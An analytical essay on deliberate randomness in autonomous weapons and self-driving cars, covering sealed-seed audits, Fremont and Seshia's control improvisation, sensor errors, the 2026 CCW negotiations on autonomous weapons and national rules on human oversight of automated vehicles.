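A random choice can meet these conditions when the reasons favor no option over the others, but not when it overrides a reason. Kozlovski's doctor, who has no decisive reason to prefer either patient, could draw lots without ignoring any reason. A car programmed to keep driving at one pedestrian in 1,000 sometimes fails to brake even though it has detected a person in its path, which is a decisive reason to brake.

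The convoy's roads differ in danger and become equally dangerous only on average, when the enemy responds as well as it can to the convoy's odds of taking each road. In the game of chicken, the car's average loss in the mixed equilibrium is also the same whether it yields or goes, so averages do not distinguish the acceptable random choice from the unacceptable one.

The two cases differ once somebody learns the missing fact. If scouts see the enemy waiting on A, the commander can ignore the draw and take B, and the convoy is better off. The car's threat, however, works only if the car sometimes carries it out after detecting that someone has stepped into the road. A draw is compatible with tracking when it fills in for information nobody has or for a reason that does not exist, but not when it replaces a reason the system already has.

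Someone must also be able to verify all this, and one run of a random system proves very little. About 900 draws would be enough to check a one-in-three probability to within three percentage points. Testing is less useful for showing that a forbidden option never comes up, since an option that is absent from 3,000 draws could still have a probability as high as one in 1,000. It is better to remove forbidden options before the draw with a short, readable rule, and to inspect that rule.

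### Explaining the odds and explaining the draw

Suppose the convoy takes road A and drives into an ambush. Investigators may ask why A was an option and why it had a probability of one third. The commander can answer both questions fully by showing the calculation behind the odds.

They may also ask why the convoy took A that morning. It took A because the computer generated the number 0.21, which is below one third. This makes the choice traceable, but there was no reason to prefer A to B, so a later explanation that A looked quieter would be made up.

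The families of the dead may find this hard to accept. Grinbaum admits that people often consider random draws unfair, and mentions France's system for allocating university places. But Robbins wants explanations so that people can challenge a decision, and the families can still dispute whether A should have been an option, whether its odds were right and whether the draw was honest. An army can usually answer the first two points by explaining its rule. It has to prove that the draw was honest without revealing its draws in advance.

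### Sealing the seed

In the interview with Orange, Frédéric Serval, who manages a data analysis department at Lego, objects that his code would generate the same sequence on a colleague's machine ten days later. This is useful to an auditor, because anyone with the seed can repeat the draws. The auditor still needs proof that nobody swapped the seed afterwards.

Cryptographers solve this with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to a long random seed, or find another seed with the same fingerprint. An audit could then go as follows:

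1. Before the mission, the army generates a seed, gives its fingerprint to an inspector and keeps the seed secret.
2. During the mission, the software uses the seed for every draw and records the situation, the options and their probabilities.
3. When the routes no longer matter, the army gives the inspector the seed and the record.
4. The inspector checks that the seed matches the fingerprint, repeats the draws and compares the results with what the convoy did.

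An enemy who stole the fingerprint could not use it to predict the route. If an officer had sent the convoy down route A for private reasons and then looked for a seed to justify the choice, that seed would not match the fingerprint.

A seed taken from the clock, to the nearest second, has only 86,400 possible values in a day, and an enemy could try them all. The army could also test many seeds before sealing one that gives the routes it wants. To prevent this, the inspector can supply a second random number after receiving the fingerprint, and the software can combine it with the seed. The army needs a new seed for each mission, because revealing an old one would otherwise reveal future draws. It should also send fingerprints of the records as it makes them, so nobody can rewrite the list of options later.

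A regulator could audit a car company in the same way, but the audit would show only that the draw was not rigged. The company would pass even if the draw was between two options that should never have been on the list.

### Control improvisation

A planner that randomises among routes needs a way to keep the bad ones off the list, even when an opponent is moving too. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, provide one. They extend a technique called control improvisation, which Seshia and other colleagues had earlier applied to music. The designer specifies three things:

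- Hard constraints, which must always hold.
- Soft constraints, which must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
- A cap, ρ, on the probability of any one behaviour.

Their example is a drone patrolling a map of 7 by 7 squares while another, possibly hostile, drone moves around it. The hard constraints are that the patrol must visit four sites within 30 moves and never collide with the other drone. The soft constraint is that, with a probability of at least 3/4, the patrol visits no site twice.

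An ordinary planner might find one reliable way to do this and repeat it whenever the other drone behaved the same way, so an observer could learn the route. A cap of 1/1,000 prevents that. It also requires at least 1,000 permitted routes, because 999 routes with a probability of at most 1/1,000 each would add up to less than 1. At least 750 of them must also satisfy the soft constraint, since together they need a probability of 3/4. In general, the planner needs

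permitted routes ≥ 1/ρ

permitted routes that also satisfy the soft constraint ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ

These routes have to remain available whatever the other drone does, because a million routes are no use if it can block all but one.

Fremont and Seshia count the available routes by working backwards from the end. In their example, a counter starts at 0 and must stay between −2 and 2. The planner and an opponent take turns to add 1, subtract 1 or leave it alone, with two turns each. For the planner's turns, the method adds up the ways to succeed after each possible move. For the opponent's turns, it assumes the move that leaves the fewest. The planner has at least four ways to succeed, whatever the opponent does. One begins with subtracting, two with leaving the counter alone and one with adding. If the planner chooses these first moves with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and chooses its second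 move in the same way, all four are equally likely against an opponent that always leaves the fewest ways to succeed.

Suppose the counter should also end at 0 or above at least half the time. Only one of the guaranteed ways achieves this, so against some opponents that sequence needs a probability of 1/2. The cap then cannot be below 1/2, even though four sequences are permitted. The designer has to relax either the soft constraint or the cap.

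The patrol drone has far more routes to choose from. The smallest possible cap was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so it always had at least 450 billion. Fremont and Seshia simulated eight flights, four against a drone that chased it and four against one that flew in a loop, and it never collided. They also proved that, for constraints of this kind, a computer can find the most random acceptable plan in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

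This puts the conditions for control into a form that people can inspect. Reasons that forbid something become hard constraints, and preferences become soft ones. Somebody has to decide which is which, and can be asked to defend the decision. A rule against visiting a site twice can be soft, because a second visit only wastes a little time. If a car's designers made "do not hit pedestrians" a soft constraint, with ε set at one in a million, they would be permitting the deliberate collisions that make a game of chicken work.

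A low cap does not guarantee that an enemy will be surprised. A thousand routes may cross the same square on the tenth move, and an enemy who discovers this can wait there. Fremont and Seshia suggest controlling such patterns more directly in future work. A cap also does not determine the best odds. With two roads, a cap of 1/2 forces the convoy to choose each with equal probability, but the convoy does best by taking B two times in three, which requires a cap of at least 2/3. Someone still has to work out what the enemy would gain from each remaining pattern.

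### When the sensors are wrong

The hard constraints "always" hold only if the designers' assumptions are correct. In the patrol example, they assume that the other drone cannot enter the four sites or a fifth square in the centre, and that the planner knows where both drones are. If the cameras miss the other drone or place it in the wrong square, the planner may choose a move that is safe according to its map but causes a collision.

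Small error rates add up. Suppose the drone misjudges the other's position on one move in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 30 moves is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

Most of these errors may be harmless, but the proof no longer rules out a collision on those patrols.

The gap is more serious in a weapon. Its designers may want a hard constraint against attacking civilian vehicles, but the software can only rule out attacks on what its network classifies as civilian vehicles. If the network classifies a tractor under a tarpaulin as a tank, the weapon can attack the tractor without breaking any constraint. Tracking has then failed before the random draw, and auditing the seed would not reveal the error.

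Randomising can also make such errors harder to find in advance. Engineers can fly a single route repeatedly and look for places where the sensors perform badly. With 1,000 routes, the sensors will record the ground from many more angles and in many more combinations, some of them untested. The engineers could add a hard constraint that keeps the drone away from untested areas, but this would reduce unpredictability somewhat. If only 200 permitted routes remain, the cap on each route's probability cannot be lower than 1/200.

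The drone can sometimes detect that an assumption has failed. Fremont and Seshia note that a planner may then have to make a new plan, for example if the other drone appears in a square it was not supposed to be able to enter. But the drone will not make a new plan if its camera misses the other drone.

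## What governments require of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars

Hard constraints and sealed seeds bind an army only if its government adopts them. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

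### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument". They will decide whether it binds anyone only after the experts have finished. The UN Secretary-General had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, as the UN disarmament office notes in UNODA's *What are LAWS?*

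Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened during the last night. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, the diplomats had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

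Russia holds that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In a transcript of a September meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate calls human control important but wants each state to choose its own methods. The delegate also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol, arguing that the law of war was written for human decisions about targets.

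The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome of the Geneva talks and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised a diluted mandate that delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". It is a step forward in that the experts now have to draft a text, but Russia or the United States can still veto it.

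Campaigners' counts of supporting states differ because they use different criteria. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 130 states had at some time supported a binding instrument in general, and that 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, would negotiate on the basis of the experts' existing text. But those 76 had endorsed versions that predated the experts' final week of talks, when the text changed a great deal.

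The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. No state could then veto the text. But the United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not bind them either.

### What the experts' text requires

The experts' chair, a Dutch ambassador, kept a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over a weapon's use and effects. It lists ways to achieve this:

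- A person assesses whether an attack is lawful.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting its targets, its area, how long it operates and how many attacks it may make.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the terms of its mission without a person, for example by learning in the field.
- People can switch it off in time, or it can disable itself.

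These are close to Wood's limits for the anti-tank weapon, and they do not require anyone to approve each attack. The draft uses the weaker word "should" for this list, but flatly prohibits weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

The December draft did not mention explainability. It called for understandable controls and for testing and training, so that commanders and operators know what a weapon can do and what effects to expect. These provisions resemble the first half of the tracing condition, and separate clauses on accountability resemble the second. However, the draft does not require the same person to satisfy both halves, so it would allow the arrangement that worried Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which programmers understand a weapon and commanders are accountable for it.

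Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and asked the chair to restore those terms. The June draft included a clause requiring all four. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, describes how the experts deleted that clause in September, along with much else.

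| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on people's role | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Operation is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No | Yes | No |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| No major change to the mission without a person | Yes | Yes | No |
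| Limit on the number of attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| New review after significant modifications | Yes | Yes | No |

States that wanted to keep the older wording in the first row, including Portugal and Pakistan, feared that changing the word order to "control and human judgement" would allow control by a machine. Pakistan had defined human judgement as deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and human control as being able to act on that judgement by starting, changing or stopping an attack.

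Russia, India and Israel objected that "traceability" and "explainability" had no clear meaning. In response, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them, and explainability as understanding them in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey objected that nobody could demand absolute predictability from systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that. Pakistan's reply seems right, since people can require a weapon to be predictable enough for a particular use. It is odd for NATO members to give up traceability and explainability, because NATO committed to both in its own principles.

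The clause on anticipating effects raised a harder legal question, whether a weapon is lawful only if people can foresee its effects. Israel argued that the law instead requires a reasonable effort to assess harm from the information available before an attack. The United States considered the clause redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria said that the clause fully reflected existing law and that nobody had objected to it before. Israel is right that soldiers need not foresee everything. But a commander with no idea what a weapon will do cannot judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive, so the law must already require some ability to anticipate effects.

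*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats led the deletions in the last 15 hours of the talks. They reportedly also removed a requirement that people review AI-selected targets before an attack. Deleting a clause from a non-binding text does not change the law of war, but the experts will presumably start their next draft from the shorter version. The chair told the September meeting that the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

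### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires the armed forces to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling it by hand.

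The two phrases are therefore closer in meaning than the diplomatic dispute suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that control requires an operator at the moment of attack. Some of the directive's rules would help a weapon meet their conditions. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need.

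The directive's word "appropriate" gives an outsider no way to show that a weapon has failed, because the Pentagon decides both how much judgment is appropriate and whether a weapon allows it. "Meaningful" is no more precise as an ordinary word, but the theory behind it has conditions that someone could test. For example, a weapon that does not respond to a reason that matters fails the tracking condition, whatever its owner thinks.

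The directive is also a policy that the government can rewrite. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, and Yu reports that no new version had appeared by late September. The January 2023 version was then still the latest published.

A company can also set limits, but only by refusing to sell. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those terms in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

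Neither phrase is well suited to software that only recommends targets. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If people approved and carried out each strike, no autonomous weapon was involved, but Wood's worry about people who approve whatever the software suggests would still apply.

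### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular target. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

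Reviewers can judge a rifle mostly by its design, but for an autonomous weapon they must also consider the surroundings, because a sensor that reliably finds ships at sea may be useless in a harbour. They therefore need test results from realistic conditions and may approve the weapon only for certain uses. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so other states usually cannot check whether the review was thorough.

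The definition the experts adopted in September makes it less clear what a state must review. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together and can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that modern forces connect sensors, analysis programs and weapons in networks, where a different sensor may find the target each time. Under the new wording, equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a review because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

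The chair thought that the new wording meant the same as the old. If it does not, armies face a great deal of work. A network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and four weapons has 200 possible chains of one sensor, one program and one weapon, and its engineers may add more sensors later. Reviewers could instead approve the rules by which the network forms a chain, such as a rule that no weapon may fire on the report of an untested sensor. But they would then be reviewing software rules as much as a weapon, and few lawyers have experience of that.

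### Who must be able to intervene in a car

Rules for self-driving cars are further advanced than those for autonomous weapons. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes technical standards that most European countries, Japan and others apply. Its Regulation 157, from 2020, lets a car drive itself in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. In January 2026, one of the Forum's working parties approved drafts of much broader rules for automated driving, with or without a driver, and the Forum scheduled a vote on them for June.

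Under Regulation 157, the driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must check that the driver is available. When the car needs the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds for a response before it starts to stop on its own. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact and warned the operator even later.

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government therefore cannot authorise a car as self-driving if its safety depends on someone monitoring it. Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", who must take over when the car gives due warning but generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. Others will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator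 will be responsible for overseeing their journeys. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and put itself into a state of minimal risk. Letting the supervisor stop the car but not force it to do something dangerous is sensible when the supervisor sees the street only through cameras.

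In the United States, the federal government mainly regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. California requires a communication link between a driverless test car and a remote operator. Because an empty car has no driver to ticket, a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule. Texas requires a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, and treats the system's owner as the operator under traffic law.

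### What a car must record

Regulation 157 requires the car to record when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or suffered a serious fault. Investigators can then establish whether the person or the software was driving, but usually not why the software did what it did.

Germany demands more for cars without drivers. Whenever the supervisor intervenes, the car swerves unexpectedly, or there is an accident or a near miss, the company must store the car's position and speed, the weather and surroundings, the manoeuvres the supervisor approved and the commands that came from outside. California requires companies to record the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. In Tempe, such a recording would have covered the whole time the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

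The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes. The British Act lets ministers require companies to collect and share data, and sets up inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured.

All this makes a car's decisions traceable to some extent, but not necessarily explainable.

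### How safe a car must be

The British Act aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these cars. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver used in Waymo's comparisons. The drafts of the new UN rules use a standard similar to the Act's.

Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and gives a formula for one common danger. When another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed, the automated car must avoid hitting it if

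time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The first term is the time a car needs in hand if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay before it brakes. If the automated car is closing at 10 metres per second (22 mph), it must avoid every collision with more than about 1.2 seconds to spare. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand.

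A 2022 European Union regulation suggests, as a guide only, a target for fully automated vehicles of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, a little over a quarter of the American rate. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its cars met this target. At the same speed, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

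Regulators therefore ask for other evidence too. A company seeking approval under the new UN rules would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that its car is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Auditors would examine how the company manages safety, and testers would try the car on tracks and public roads. The company would also have to report problems after the car went on sale.

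The US federal government does not approve cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, but these standards do not measure how well software drives. NHTSA can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. States can also withdraw permission, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 and when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. This system lets new cars reach the road sooner, but the public may discover a fault before the regulator does.

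### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" AI, including record-keeping, human oversight, and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. The Act mostly exempts cars from these duties, even for software that prevents crashes, because the EU already approves vehicles under separate laws. The Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

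Setting the requirements for cars in vehicle rules spares carmakers a second set of inspections. It also lets the Commission adapt the duty of human oversight to cars that no human supervises. The disadvantage is that the AI Act doesn't specify how explainable a car must be, because that depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's image-recognition software is also sold to the police, the exemption does not cover the police version. The preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason looks weaker after the Geneva conference, because states have not yet agreed to negotiate any specific international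 rules on military AI.

### Why the two kinds of rule differ

Diplomats argue about how to keep people in control of weapons, while the British government will authorise a self-driving car only if it can drive without anyone monitoring it. This is partly because regulators can count crashes and know roughly how often human drivers hurt people, so they can check whether a machine does better. Nobody has a comparable figure for soldiers' mistakes, and armies have little reason to publish one. Enemies also change tactics, so an error rate measured one year may not hold the next.

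A car crash is nearly always a failure, so people can agree that fewer crashes are better. A weapon that kills may be working as intended. To judge it by its results, people would first have to agree which deaths were lawful, and proportionality has no agreed scale. Voters can also complain to the regulator about driverless cars on their streets, but civilians in a foreign war usually have no regulator they can complain to.

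Requirements for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars differ less in practice than in slogans. The experts' drafts would allow a weapon to operate unsupervised if people had limited its task beforehand. Road law has moved human control from the driver to licensed companies and supervisors. Either arrangement could count as control under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Road law is stronger on one point, because it specifies in advance which organisation must answer for the machine.

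### Deliberate randomness

None of these rules mentions machines that deliberately choose at random, but several limit them indirectly. A convoy that chooses randomly between two lawful roads would have satisfied the December draft on weapons, because its commander can anticipate and limit the effects of both. The June draft required predictability, which would have ruled out every mixed strategy if it meant that people must foresee each action, but would have allowed the convoy if they only had to know the possible actions and their effects. The requirement was deleted in September, and the question was left unanswered.

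A car designed to sometimes not brake for pedestrians, so that they wait, would violate safety rules similar to Regulation 157, because its collisions would be foreseeable and preventable. A careful and competent driver would not drive this way either.

It is harder to say whether Grinbaum's lottery would be legal. German law requires a driverless car to give human life the highest priority, and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone. The EU's 2022 regulation contains a similar ban. A lottery that ignores age and sex seems to comply with both. The German law does not settle whether a car may draw lots between one person and five, although an ethics commission that advised the German government in 2017 thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries could be justified.

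A regulator might also fail to notice that a car makes some decisions at random. If a car were programmed not to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000, a tester who sent a dummy into its path 50 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing it stop every time. The tester would be much more likely to find out by reading the code, or if a rule required the company to disclose every random choice its software makes.
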